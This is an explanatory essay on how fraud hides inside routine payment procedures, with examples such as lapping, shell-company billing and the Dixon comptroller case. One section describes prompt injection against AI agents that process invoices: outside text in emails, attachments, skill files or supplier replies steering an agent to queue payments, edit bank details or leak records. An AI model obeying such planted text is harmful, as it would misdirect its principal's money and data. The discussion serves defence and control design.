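# How fraud hides in routine procedure, and what this predicts for AI agents that act for others

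## How payments are approved, and how AI agents do such work

Many frauds against organizations succeed because the harmful step looks like something the staff do every day. A false invoice reaches the accounts office with real ones, and a clerk handles it the same way. AI agents, software that acts on someone's behalf, now do part of this work, and much of the text they work from comes from outside the organization. Paying a supplier is a good first example because the procedure is old and nearly every organization has a version of it.

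### An honest invoice for $8,400

An imaginary firm of 40 people repairs industrial pumps. Its workshop needs 60 pump seals, which a regular supplier sells for $140 each, or $8,400 in all.

The workshop manager writes a purchase order, a numbered document listing the item, quantity, price and supplier, and the finance manager approves it. The order records, before any bill arrives, what the firm agreed to buy and that someone with authority wanted it. The finance manager takes the workshop manager's word that the workshop needs 60 seals and that $140 is a fair price.

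A week later the boxes arrive. The storekeeper counts the seals and signs a receiving report. This step checks whether the goods arrived and how many there were. Everyone later in the process trusts that the storekeeper opened the boxes rather than copying the figure from the delivery note.

Then the supplier emails its invoice. Thrift (2026) warns in *Three-Way Matching for Small Businesses* that an invoice can look ordinary and still bill for 120 units when 100 arrived, repeat a bill the firm has already paid, or charge a price nobody approved. A clerk who asks only whether the invoice looks reasonable relies on one document to prove three facts: that someone authorized the purchase, that the goods came, and that the supplier billed the agreed amount. In a three-way match, the payables clerk, who handles the bills the firm owes, checks these facts separately by comparing the invoice with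 the purchase order and the receiving report before paying. Here all three documents show 60 seals, and the invoice price matches the order price.

Rockefeller University's *Two-Way and Three-Way Matches* requires the three documents to agree before payment, and AccountingCoach's *Accounts Payable Process* describes the same rule for businesses generally. If the documents disagree, staff investigate before paying. This may mean contacting the supplier, according to *Three-way matching in accounts payable*, a guide from the software company Sage.

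The match only compares documents, so if the order and the receiving report are false in the same way, a false invoice will agree with them. The check is weaker still for services, because there are no goods to count on delivery. For consulting, repairs and similar services, Rockefeller University compares only the order and the invoice. If the pump firm had bought $8,400 of repairs, no storekeeper would have checked the purchase before the firm paid the bill.

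The match described in Sage's guide compares quantities, prices and item descriptions, but not bank accounts. The clerk takes the supplier's account number from the vendor master file, the firm's list of approved suppliers and their bank details, rather than from the invoice. This checks whether the firm has approved the supplier, but the clerk has to trust whoever last edited the entry. If someone enters the wrong account number, every later payment to the supplier goes to the wrong account, even when the invoices are genuine.

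Who must approve a payment depends on its amount. Suppose the clerk can approve up to $1,000, the finance manager up to $10,000, and the owner anything larger. The $8,400 invoice goes to the finance manager, who sees a one-line summary with the three documents attached and trusts that the clerk compared them. These limits ensure that someone senior sees a large invoice. But they apply to each invoice separately, so if someone splits the purchase into ten invoices of $840, the clerk can approve them all without anyone senior seeing them.

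The finance manager approves the payment, the bank sends the money, and the clerk records it. At the end of the month, someone reconciles the accounts by comparing the bank statement with the firm's own records. A payment of $8,400 appears in both, so no money left the bank without an entry to explain it. Only the storekeeper has looked at anything other than records. If the account number in the vendor master file had belonged to a thief, the bank statement and the firm's records would still agree, and the firm would probably find out only when the supplier asked for its money.

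The firm deliberately divides these steps among several people so that no one party can complete and conceal a sensitive task alone. Accountants call this segregation of duties. According to AccountingCoach, stealing then takes more than one dishonest person, and companies with too few staff to divide the duties run a greater risk of theft. A firm of 40 may well have two people in its finance office, and when one goes on holiday, the other does both jobs.

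### Fraud by insiders and fraud by outsiders

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), the main professional body for fraud investigators, collects cases of occupational fraud. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) defines occupational fraud as using one's job to enrich oneself by deliberately misusing the employer's resources or assets. External fraud comes from people who do not work for the victim, such as suppliers, customers or strangers.

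Occupational fraud and external fraud can divert the same payment by putting the same wrong account number in the vendor master file. A payables clerk who replaces the supplier's account number with a private one commits occupational fraud. A stranger who poses as the supplier and emails the clerk a "new" account number commits external fraud, of the kind known as business email compromise. The clerk already has access to the file and knows who checks it, while the stranger has neither advantage and needs an honest employee to make the change. The distinction is less clear when insiders and outsiders work together, as when an employee tells a bidder which criteria will win a contract.

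Fraud examiners estimate, from judgment rather than measurement, that organizations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists about $3 billion in losses from business email compromise for 2025, based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

The 5% figure calls for caution, since ACFE itself writes that the true extent of fraud "may never be fully measurable". The Journal of Accountancy reported that, for the 2014 edition, ACFE asked more than 1,400 examiners what share of revenue organizations lose, and the median answer was also 5%. Getting the same number twelve years apart makes it look like a rule of thumb in the profession. *Culture Technology, and Vigilance* (2025), from the Center for Audit Quality, an American auditors' group, describes a survey about US public companies in which the median known loss was about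 1% of revenue. When respondents were asked to allow for undetected fraud at a typical company, their median estimate was 2.5%. The survey covers a narrower group of organizations than ACFE's, so it does not refute the 5%, but it does show how much any such figure depends on guesses about undetected fraud. The FBI's total has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out whatever victims did not report.

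### The same invoice through an AI agent

Suppose the pump firm now gives the payables clerk's work to an AI agent. The agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text in response. A model cannot open a mailbox or pay a bill by itself, so the software around it provides tools for reading the mail, finding a purchase order, looking up a supplier and queuing a payment. To use a tool, the model writes a request, known as a tool call, in a fixed format that includes the tool's name and the details it needs, such as an order number. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next request. One invoice might take a dozen tool calls.

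The firm is the agent's principal, the person or organization on whose behalf it acts. The agent has only the authority the firm has delegated to it, such as a login to the accounting system and the right to queue payments for approval. A payment sent under that login is the firm's payment, whether a clerk or an agent prepared it.

The agent also needs to know how this firm wants its invoices handled. It can get this from a skill file, a reusable package of instructions and helper files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The finance manager might write one, covering which documents to compare and when to ask a person. The firm might instead download one that a stranger wrote, in which case both the procedure and the paperwork come from outside the firm.

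When none of the documents is fraudulent, the agent finds 60 seals on all three, takes the account number from the vendor master file, and writes a summary for the finance manager, who approves the payment. The table shows where text from outside the firm can enter the process.

| Step | What the agent does | Text from outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Loads the skill file for invoices | The whole file, if the firm got it elsewhere |
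| Invoice | Opens the supplier's email and attachment | The email and the invoice, including any text too small or faint for a person to notice |
| Purchase order | Retrieves the order from the firm's system | Item descriptions that staff pasted from the supplier's catalogue |
| Receipt of goods | Retrieves the receiving report | The supplier's delivery note, if the storekeeper scanned it in |
| Three-way match | Compares the documents and emails the supplier about any mismatch | The supplier's reply |
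| Vendor master file | Looks up the bank account | Names and notes from the supplier's registration form |
| Approval | Writes a summary for the finance manager | Anything the agent carries over from the documents above |
| Payment | Queues $8,400 for the bank | None, if the account number comes from the firm's own file |
| Reconciliation | Compares the bank statement with the ledger | Payment references that other parties typed |

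A human clerk reads most of this material too, but a model can more easily confuse it with instructions, because the finance manager's orders, the supplier's email and the results of each tool call all reach the model as one long run of text. Developers label the parts by origin and train models to put the principal's instructions first. This training creates a strong tendency to do so but does not guarantee it.

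Prompt injection is text in outside content that gets an AI system to do something its principal did not ask for. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recounts that early attacks could be as simple as editing a Wikipedia article to include a direct command to AI agents. As models became less likely to obey such commands, attackers turned to messages that resemble ordinary business correspondence, with a plausible task and a claim that the agent already has permission.

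In OpenAI's analysis, an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The right-hand column of the table lists possible sources, and an agent that processes invoices cannot do its job without them. The sinks depend on what the firm has delegated. They can include queuing a payment, editing the vendor master file and sending email, which can carry confidential records out of the firm. An agent that can only read invoices and draft summaries has hardly any sinks of its own, although a misleading summary can still lead the finance manager to approve the wrong thing.

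The company compares the agent to a customer service worker who can grant refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie to this worker, so its software caps refunds regardless of what the worker believes. The pump firm's approval limit can serve the same purpose if the accounting system enforces it. If the limit is written only in the skill file, it is just one more piece of text that influences the model's decision.

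### How much firms delegate in 2026

Agents have advanced furthest in the early steps. *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026*, from the research company Forrester, highlights invoice capture (reading the bill and entering its data), matching, and handling exceptions such as missing purchase orders. Forrester says invoice capture already runs without human attention at many organizations. This step also takes in the most outside text. Forrester cautions buyers that vendors use "agentic" far more widely than their products' autonomy justifies.

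A survey suggests that companies are cautious about letting finance work run with little human input. Forrester Consulting questioned 1,279 finance decision-makers in February and March 2026 for a study that the payments company Airwallex commissioned. On average, 11% of their finance workflows ran autonomously with minimal human input, and they expected 16% within a year. Airwallex has a commercial interest in the subject. The firms also had between 201 and 1,000 employees, so the figures may not hold for a business of 40. A finance director at a British travel technology company described bots that read emails from partners, work out what each partner wants, fetch documents from the company's records and reply, though staff still make a final check.

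PYMNTS's *Finance Embraces Gen AI but Stops Short of Autonomous Cash Management* (2026) reports that about 80% of finance teams use generative AI for cash flow management, which means planning and controlling money coming in and going out. That is up from 16% a year earlier. Only 5% use AI agents for this work, compared with 6% in 2025. Finance teams quickly adopted AI as an adviser but gave it almost no new power to act.

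Their reluctance is well founded. The trade outlet PYMNTS argues in *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) that the biggest risk from a finance agent is its authority, more than any figures it might make up, because a single agent may be able to create vendors, approve invoices and release payments. At the pump firm, one login would then cover the clerk's job, the finance manager's approval and the upkeep of the vendor master file, and one misleading email could affect all three.

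## What procedural camouflage means

A thief's account number in the pump firm's vendor master file is a case of procedural camouflage, which means placing a harmful step inside a routine so that it passes every check the routine applies. Three conditions have to hold:

1. The step belongs to a sequence that the victim normally performs.
2. The step passes each check in that sequence.
3. The harm depends on a fact that none of the checks tests.

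A payables clerk who swaps the seal supplier's account number for a private one meets all three conditions. Paying suppliers is normal work for the firm, and the $8,400 payment passes the three-way match, the approval limit and the reconciliation. The harm depends on who owns the account, which no step in the sequence establishes.

Whether a fraud is caught depends on the checks people actually carry out, whatever the written procedure requires. A storekeeper who has stopped opening boxes and copies the quantity from the delivery note still produces a receiving report. A supplier can then send 50 seals, bill for 60 and be paid in full. A more attentive storekeeper would have caught this fraud, but closer attention to the documents would not have caught the swapped account number.

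The term "procedural camouflage" only describes a fraud. It is not a legal category, and it does not explain why nobody checked the fact that mattered.

### The nearest idea in criminology

The closest established idea comes from the criminologists Michael Benson and Sally Simpson. In *White-Collar Crime*, they and their colleagues assume that every crime depends on an offender recognizing an opportunity, and they look for the conditions that create such opportunities in business. *Organising the Monies of Corporate Financial Crimes via Organisational Structures* (Lord, van Wingerde and Campbell, 2018) summarizes three properties from Benson and Simpson's account. The offender has legitimate access to the place where the crime happens. The offender is physically separate from the likely victims, as when a company deceives investors. The criminal acts look common and routine within the occupation,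 which gives them "a superficial appearance of legitimacy" and makes them easy to conceal.

The dishonest payables clerk in a firm of 40 people has legitimate access but hardly any distance from the victim. The reverse is true of a stranger who emails a false change of bank details. Both rely on the appearance of legitimacy, and procedural camouflage concerns this shared property. Its definition is stricter than Benson and Simpson's phrase, because an act can look routine to everyone nearby and still not be camouflaged if it fails a check as soon as someone runs it.

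Writers on white-collar crime have defined it both by who commits it and by the technique used. The sociologist Edwin Sutherland introduced the term in 1939 and tied it to offenders of high social status. *White-Collar Crime* (Reurink, 2017) reviews how later writers moved toward defining it by method. In 1970 Herbert Edelhertz, an official at the US Department of Justice, proposed that the term cover illegal acts committed "by nonphysical means and by concealment or guile" for money, property or advantage. Benson and Simpson also put technique first and treat status as a source of opportunities. Critics object that such definitions pull research toward minor offenders and away from powerful ones, who can often keep their conduct out of the criminal courts. Procedural camouflage, a concept built around invoices and clerks, carries the same risk, because the people with most control over a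 routine may never need to disguise anything.

### Concealment, impersonation, collusion and override

Concealment hides a harm that has already happened, as when a clerk takes money and then deletes the ledger entry. Camouflage comes earlier, and when it works it leaves little to hide, because the records truthfully show that the firm paid $8,400 to the account on file. A clerk may do both, for instance by camouflaging the payment and then intercepting the supplier's reminder that the bill is overdue.

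Impersonation means lying about one's identity. A stranger might pose as a supplier to get a false account number into the payment routine, while a dishonest clerk uses a real name and an ordinary login. Impersonation can also succeed without a routine to hide in, as when a caller claims to be a police officer and staff obey an extraordinary order.

Collusion is harder to separate from procedural camouflage. If the storekeeper signs for 60 seals knowing that none came, the count was the right test, and the storekeeper lied about its result. The payables clerk and the finance manager don't know this, and the documents they receive match. The fraud needs collusion between the supplier and the storekeeper, and camouflage to get past everyone else.

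In an override, someone with authority sets a check aside, so the harmful step never has to pass it. Large frauds by senior executives can combine override with camouflage. Reurink describes schemes in which top managers use false accounts to create fictional profits, then collect real money through dividends, bonuses and share options. The executives override the controls on the accounts when they dictate the figures. The bonuses then go through the company's normal channels, and a payroll clerk who checks each one against the reported profit will find it correct. The criminologists Kitty Calavita and Henry Pontell call such looting collective embezzlement, because it takes a network of accomplices inside and outside the firm.

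### Hard cases

A mechanic who carries a box of seals to a car in front of colleagues is stealing from the firm openly, because nobody's normal work includes that step. If the mechanic instead books the seals out to a repair job that does not exist, the theft looks like something staff do every day. It meets the definition of procedural camouflage if nobody compares the parts with the finished repair.

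A manager who tells the clerk to pay an invoice at once and ignore the missing receiving report has not camouflaged the payment either, because it fails the three-way match and the clerk knows it. But many organizations have a procedure for urgent payments, and some use it so often that it is itself routine. If the pump firm lets a manager's signature replace the receiving report in an emergency, a manager who invents an emergency satisfies the only check that applies.

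An honest error can leave the same paperwork as a fraud. Suppose the supplier really changes banks but mistypes its new account number in the letter, and the pump firm copies the number faithfully. The payment goes to a stranger and all three conditions hold, but nobody arranged it. The error is not camouflage, because "placing" a harmful step implies a person who knows the untested fact and counts on nobody testing it. The firm cannot see this difference when it pays. A control that establishes who owns the account would stop both the fraud and the error, whereas a search for dishonest staff would miss the error. Because the paperwork is the same in both cases, investigators who want to prove fraud need evidence from outside the payment file, such as a link between the clerk and the account.

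The last case is a contract that is lawful, properly approved and bad for the firm. The owner reads a three-year maintenance contract, sees that the price is twice the going rate, and signs. This is a poor decision, but the harm isn't camouflaged, because it comes from the price and the owner examined the price. If the workshop manager recommended the same contract in return for a secret payment from the contractor, the harm would be camouflaged, because no approval step checks whether the person recommending a supplier is being paid by it.

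In an awkward intermediate case, the contractor puts a steep automatic price rise on page 40, where anyone who reads that far can see it, but knows that the owner never reads that far. Under the rule that only checks people really perform count, this is procedural camouflage, even though it may be legal. The definition therefore covers some conduct that a court would not call fraud. That seems acceptable for a concept about how harm gets through a procedure, but it means that "camouflaged" should not be used to mean "criminal".

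### Why routine lowers scrutiny

When a check is missing, camouflage works on even the most careful staff. But people also let through false claims they could have tested, and psychologists have offered competing explanations for this.

Truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine set out in *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* (2014), holds that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. In Levine's account, the possibility of a lie does not come to mind in ordinary communication, so people never weigh the evidence. In a web summary also called *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, he argues that this default is useful because communication could not function without it and because most people are honest most of the time.

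The usual laboratory experiment cannot show this directly, because participants are asked whether a speaker is lying, which puts the idea in their heads. Even with that prompt, people without special training judged only 54% of statements correctly in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis of more than 200 studies, as *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* reports. They recognized 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. Levine expects the detection of lies to fall close to zero when people are not prompted. As an example, Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, points to experiments in which a research assistant poses as another participant and the real participants almost never suspect it.

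Believing every message can still be a good policy when lies are rare. If one message in a hundred is a lie, a person who believes them all is right 99 times. A person who judges each message with the accuracy found in the laboratory is right about 61 times, and most of the mistakes are honest messages wrongly doubted. This count gives every mistake the same weight, however. In a payments office, doubting an honest invoice may lead only to a phone call, while believing a false one may cost $8,400. Levine accepts that suspicion is worth having where deception is common or especially harmful.

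General warnings to be suspicious do not solve the problem. In the experiments Levine reviews, suspicion made people better at recognizing lies but worse at recognizing truths, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. People did much better when they could compare a statement with known facts, consider the speaker's motives and judge whether the story was plausible. Most of this research concerns people listening to speakers, so applying it to a clerk with a stack of invoices is an extrapolation, but the findings suggest that the clerk should look up who owns the account rather than study the tone of the email.

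The main criticism of the theory comes from the psychologist Chris Street, who objects in *ALIED* (2015) that Levine's list of triggers is open-ended. If a person believes a lie, no trigger was strong enough, and if the person doubts it, whatever caused the doubt counts as a trigger. This makes it hard to think of a result that would contradict the theory. Street calls the theory a useful framework that describes more than it predicts.

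In Street's alternative, belief is an informed guess. People prefer evidence about the particular statement, such as a confession that it is false. When that evidence is weak, they rely on what they know about the situation. Since most people tell the truth in daily life, the best guess is usually that a statement is true. People who expect lies, such as police officers, tend to judge statements as false. Street also cites experiments in which people leaned toward disbelief as quickly and effortlessly as toward belief, which is hard to explain if disbelief always requires overcoming a default of belief. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* offers some support, citing a meta-analysis with more than 190,000 participants in which people online rejected true information more often than they accepted false information.

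Both accounts predict that a clerk who has handled thousands of honest invoices will accept another that looks familiar, whether because doubt never arises or because honesty is the sensible guess. Street's account has the advantage of explaining why the routine itself matters, since each honest invoice strengthens the guess that the next will be honest too.

### The copying-machine experiment

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) suggests that people respond to the form of a request while ignoring its content. Just before each of 120 adults put money in a copying machine at the Graduate Center of the City University of New York, an experimenter asked to use it first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, that the experimenter was in a rush. A third group heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies",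 which adds no information because anyone who wants to use a copying machine has to make copies.

The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages. The researchers called the favour small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

| Wording of the request | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | 60% | 24% |
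| Empty reason | 93% | 24% |
| Real reason | 94% | 42% |

For small favours, the empty reason worked as well as the real one. Langer and colleagues concluded that people were following a learned script, in which a favour plus a reason leads to agreement, without taking in what the reason was. For large favours, the empty reason worked no better than giving no reason. The researchers suggested that a larger request made people pay attention. Even the real reason had a weaker effect here, and the difference it made fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

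The experiment tested each wording of the small favour on only 15 or 16 people. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman reworked the figures. Across small and large favours together, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason, 50% when given the empty reason and 62.5% when given the real one. The empty reason added 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11, so the true effect could easily be zero. For small favours alone it added 33 points, with a standard error of 14. That is better evidence, but Gelman warns that researchers who can choose among many comparisons in noisy data will often find one that looks impressive. The empty reason's effect was 33 points larger for small favours than for large ones, but this difference is also uncertain, with a standard error of 19. The experiment therefore gives little support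 to the idea that people pay more attention when the stakes rise.

*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) reports evidence against Langer and colleagues. Experimenters approached people at copying machines with reasons of different quality. Fewer people agreed when the reason was not wanting to wait than when it was feeling really sick, so they were evidently listening. Two of the studies compared new reasons with the original requests, and neither reproduced the 1978 result. Folkes did not repeat the original experiment exactly, and Langer and colleagues replied that people are "sometimes mindful and sometimes not". Gelman points out that this is a much weaker claim than the popular lesson that any reason will do.

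Langer and colleagues also ran a less famous experiment that is closer to office fraud. They collected 83 memos from secretaries' wastepaper baskets and found that 68% were unsigned requests. Then they sent 40 secretaries a memo that only told them to return it to a room that did not exist. Nine of the ten who received it as an unsigned request sent it back, compared with 18 of the 30 who received it in a less familiar form.

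This neatly illustrates how a pointless step passed as office work because it looked like office work, but the evidence is weak. The difference is statistically significant only if we assume in advance which form of the memo secretaries will return more often. And 60% of the secretaries returned the memo even when its form was unfamiliar, perhaps because returning it takes less effort than finding out what it is for.

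### What it costs to check

The secretaries' choice may have been reasonable, and so may a firm's decision to leave some facts untested. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) summarizes the argument for individuals: because most communication is honest, believing people does more good than the occasional deception does harm. By the same reasoning, a check is worth making for an organization only if it costs less than the loss it can be expected to prevent. That expected loss is at most the chance that the fact is false multiplied by the loss if it is.

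Suppose the pump firm pays 3,000 invoices a year and could phone the supplier each time to confirm the account number. If each call costs $6 in clerk time, the calls would cost $18,000 a year. If the firm would otherwise lose one payment of $8,400 every four years, the calls would save at most $2,100 a year, or 70 cents each, so the firm is right not to make them. It might reasonably phone only when a supplier's account number changes. With 30 changes a year, those calls would cost $180, and they could prevent nearly all of the same losses if those losses nearly always follow a change.

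Every firm that reasons this way, however careful, will leave many facts untested, including some that matter. We don't need truth-default theory or the copying machine study to explain this. Routine can still make the problem worse, since people who review long runs of honest records tend to miss the rare false one.

But this calculation treats false account numbers as accidents that happen at a steady rate, when a thief deliberately chooses which fact to falsify. Once someone knows that the pump firm never confirms account numbers, the chance that one is false is no longer one in 12,000, and the firm's past losses are a poor guide to future ones.

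## Embezzlement by people who run the procedure

The employee who carries out an organization's checks usually knows best which facts those checks don't test. This matters most when the same person handles money and keeps the records. That person can embezzle, which means stealing money an employer has entrusted to them, and then write a false entry to account for it. An employee who only handles cash would leave a gap in the books by stealing some, and one who only keeps the books has no money to take.

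### Lapping

Suppose the pump firm's bookkeeper collects cash from farms for pump repairs and records each payment in the customer's account. Farm A pays $1,000 and the bookkeeper pockets it. Farm A's bill still looks unpaid, so the firm will eventually send a reminder to a customer who has already paid. To prevent this, the bookkeeper credits Farm A with the next customer's money, then covers that customer's bill with money from the one after, a scheme accountants call lapping.

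| Week | Cash received | Recorded and banked | Kept by the bookkeeper | Bill that wrongly looks unpaid | Total stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 from Farm A | Nothing | $1,000 | Farm A, $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 2 | $1,500 from Farm B | $1,000, credited to Farm A | $500 | Farm B, $1,500 | $1,500 |
| 3 | $2,200 from Farm C | $1,500, credited to Farm B | $700 | Farm C, $2,200 | $2,200 |

After three weeks the farms have paid $4,700, the bank has received $2,500 and the bookkeeper has the other $2,200. One bill, also for $2,200, wrongly looks unpaid. The bookkeeper can stop stealing at any time, but has to go on lapping until someone puts the $2,200 back or cancels a bill.

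The monthly reconciliation shows no discrepancy, because every payment in the ledger also appears on the bank statement. The list of overdue bills looks normal too, since each bill is settled only about a week late. Neither check shows whose money paid which bill. Someone would have to compare the date on Farm A's receipt with the date of the ledger entry to find that out.

The bookkeeper's false credits are procedural camouflage, because crediting payments to customers is part of the bookkeeper's normal work and the false credits pass every check the firm runs on them. Pocketing the first $1,000 doesn't qualify, since nobody's job includes taking cash home.

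Lapping needs constant attention. If the bookkeeper falls ill in the fourth week, a colleague will credit Farm D's payment to Farm D. Farm C will then get a reminder and produce its receipt.

### Billing through a shell company

Stealing from outgoing payments avoids this upkeep. In a billing scheme, an employee gets the employer to pay inflated invoices, or to pay for personal purchases or fictitious goods or services. Some employees do this through a shell company, which exists on paper but does no real business.

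At the pump firm, the workshop manager could register such a company, open a bank account for it and propose it as a new supplier of pump testing. The payables clerk would add the company to the vendor master file because the form was complete and a manager had asked. The workshop manager would then write a purchase order for monthly testing at $950, and the finance manager would approve it on the workshop manager's word, as with the seals.

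Each month an invoice arrives that matches the order. No receiving report is made for a service, and $950 is within the clerk's approval limit. A careful clerk might still ask whether the testing took place, but would naturally ask the workshop manager. The monthly reconciliation shows nothing wrong either.

None of these checks shows whether anyone tested a pump or who owns the company. No customer or supplier has a reason to complain, and the books record the theft as a cost of running the workshop. Someone could discover it by looking up the company's owner, or by comparing the company's address and bank account with those of the staff.

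In ACFE's 2026 study, billing schemes of all kinds appeared in 21% of cases, with a median loss of $90,000. They ran for a median of 14 months before detection, compared with 12 months for skimming, the category that includes lapping. Billing schemes may last longer because they produce fewer complaints, but a two-month difference is weak evidence for this.

### The comptroller of Dixon, Illinois

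Rita Crundwell started working in the finance department of Dixon, a city of about 16,000 people, in 1970, while still in high school. In 1983 she became comptroller, in charge of the city's finances. She stole $53.7 million over two decades, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Dixon Comptroller Rita Crundwell Sentenced To Nearly 20 Years*. She picked up the mail, made deposits, kept the ledgers, prepared and signed cheques, and reconciled the bank accounts, according to PBS Wisconsin's *Kelly Richmond Pope, "All the Queen's Horses"*, a documentary about the case.

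On December 18, 1990, Crundwell opened a bank account in the city's name called RSCDA, for "Reserve Sewer Capital Development Account". The city had no such fund, and only she could withdraw the money. In her *Plea Agreement* with the U.S. Attorney's Office, she admitted moving money from other city accounts into the Capital Development Fund, a genuine city account. She then wrote cheques on that fund payable to "Treasurer", signed them as treasurer and deposited them in the secret account.

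On September 8, 2009, for example, she moved $350,000 through the Capital Development Fund into the secret account. She made a false invoice showing that the city had paid the State of Illinois for a sewer project. The same day she transferred $225,000 to her horse-breeding business, to cover a cheque she had written for a quarter horse named Pizzazzy Lady.

The secret account's bank statements carried the city's name and post office box, but its cheques carried only "R.S.C.D.A., c/o Rita Crundwell" and her personal box number. The bank therefore had the account on its books as the city's, and the people she paid saw nothing on the cheques to connect them with the city.

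| Step | Check it satisfied | Fact that nobody tested |
|---|---|---|
| Opened an account in the city's name | The bank was dealing with the city's own comptroller | Whether the city knew about the account |
| Moved tax money between city accounts | The instruction came from the comptroller, and the money went to a genuine city account | Why the money had to move |
| Wrote cheques to "Treasurer" | The cheques had an authorized signature and named a city office as payee | Whether the city controlled the account that received them |
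| Made invoices from the state | Auditors found a document supporting each payment | Whether the state had done the work |
| Chose which bank statements colleagues requested | The monthly treasurer's report had a statement for each account on her list | Whether the list was complete |
| Blamed budget shortfalls on late payments from the state | The council got a plausible answer | How much of the shortfall the late payments explained |

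Each transfer might look ordinary, but Judge Easterbrook (2013) wrote in *United States v. Rita Crundwell* that the thefts averaged 28% of the city's budget in the last six years. He called the scheme "not particularly sophisticated". Dixon cut its street department from nine workers to six while Crundwell told officials that a weak economy and late state payments had left the city short of money.

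Someone could notice the shortage without seeing any of Crundwell's records. According to the documentary, neighbouring Sterling had a similar population and budget but ran a surplus. About 18 months before Crundwell's arrest, Sterling's city manager wrote to ask why Dixon had such a large deficit. But Dixon's officials took their questions about money to Crundwell.

### Why the auditors missed it

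Crundwell made the false invoices to convince the city's auditors that the money leaving the Capital Development Fund had a legitimate purpose. Federal prosecutors counted 159, while the city's lawyer, Devon Bruce, counted 179. The auditors could match a payment to an invoice, but both came from Crundwell, so a match proved very little.

Clifton Gunderson, an accounting firm, had audited Dixon since 1988, according to the Star Tribune's *Minneapolis accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen will pay Illinois city $35M*. A small local firm took over in 2005 and also missed the fraud. When Dixon sued, two people who had worked on the city's account at Clifton testified that the firm did not verify the projects on the state invoices, according to Shaw Local's *Dixon to recoup $40 million* (2013). Some invoices also lacked the state's emblem or proper contact details. In the documentary, a field auditor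 agrees under Bruce's questioning that asking the city engineer about a project would have exposed the theft.

Clifton was also poorly placed to doubt the records, because it had prepared the financial statements it audited. Its staff prepared Crundwell's personal tax returns too. The 2005 return included more than $300,000 of income for which she supplied no documents, and a partner testified that the firm never asked her for any.

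Most of this evidence became public through Bruce, the lawyer suing the auditors, and some of it conflicts. He says in the documentary that banks had disclosed the secret account to Clifton several times. But in court papers against Fifth Third Bank, which held the account, he argued that the bank omitted it when auditors asked for all the city's accounts. Both statements could be true of different years, but the case settled before trial. The auditors and the bank agreed to pay $40 million, $35.15 million of it from Clifton's successor, CliftonLarsonAllen. The bank admitted no liability, and CliftonLarsonAllen's chief executive spoke of "a shared responsibility" for the failure to detect the theft.

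Easterbrook thought that the spot checks that auditing standards require should have exposed the fraud long before 2012. He was deciding an appeal about the length of Crundwell's sentence, not ruling on the auditors. But together with the field auditor's testimony, his comment suggests that the invoices passed only because the auditors' checks were weaker than they were supposed to be.

### How a colleague found the account

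Crundwell was away in October 2011 when the city clerk, Kathe Swanson, needed bank statements for the monthly treasurer's report. Crundwell had always told her to read the bank a list of the statements she wanted. Swanson recalls in the documentary that she was too busy to do that that day, so she asked for all of them.

One statement was for an account Swanson had never heard of. It showed three deposits in September, of $225,000, $210,000 and $350,000, according to FBI agent Patrick Garry's *Criminal Complaint* (2012). Swanson hid the statement in her car for a few days before telling the mayor, James Burke. Burke recalled in Shaw Local's *Dixon mayor, clerk endured 6 months of silence* (2012) that she could not connect it to anything the city was doing, and he took it to the FBI.

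Easterbrook writes that the statement reached the mayor "by accident", while federal prosecutors describe a replacement who requested and reviewed the city's statements. Swanson's account fits both descriptions. She was doing a routine task, but she made the discovery only because she changed how she did it.

Crundwell's absence alone had not exposed the fraud. Swanson had prepared the report several times before, and when Crundwell was away, a relative or another employee collected the mail and set aside the secret account's statements. As long as Swanson used the list, she saw only the accounts Crundwell wanted her to see. The bank provided the complete set from its own records, which Crundwell could not edit.

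Swanson and Burke kept quiet for about five months while the FBI traced the money. Between September 2011 and March 2012, Crundwell moved another $3.56 million into the secret account. Garry found that she withdrew $3.31 million in that period and spent only $74,274 of it on city business. FBI agents arrested her in April 2012, and a judge later sentenced her to 19 years and 7 months in prison. President Biden commuted the sentence in December 2024 (CBS News, *President Biden commutes sentence for former Dixon, Ill. Comptroller Rita Crundwell*).

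### What the 2026 study measured

Few embezzlers steal as much as Crundwell did or go undetected for as long. ACFE's 2026 study covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, with a median loss of $104,000. The mean is about $1.46 million because a few of the frauds were very large. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection, and only 5% lasted more than five years.

The figures come from an online survey, conducted between July and September 2025, of Certified Fraud Examiners, who are investigators certified by ACFE. Each examiner described the largest occupational fraud they had investigated since January 2024. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. ACFE received 10,276 responses and could use fewer than a quarter of them.

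The survey also asked how perpetrators hid the fraud, and examiners could choose more than one answer. They reported that perpetrators created false physical documents in 39% of cases, altered real ones in 33%, and destroyed or withheld physical documents in 19%. Only 11% of cases involved no concealment.

In the survey, fraudsters created false paperwork about twice as often as they removed genuine paperwork. This makes sense if the people checking want to see a document, since they may question a missing invoice but accept a false one. But the figures do not show how common procedural camouflage is, because the survey does not separate documents made to get a payment approved from those made afterward to explain it. Crundwell's false invoices, for example, were for the auditors, since she could sign the cheques herself.

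### The frauds that are missing

The study includes a fraud only if it came to light and an examiner investigated it, identified the person responsible, and chose it over every other case from the period. This selection affects the figures.

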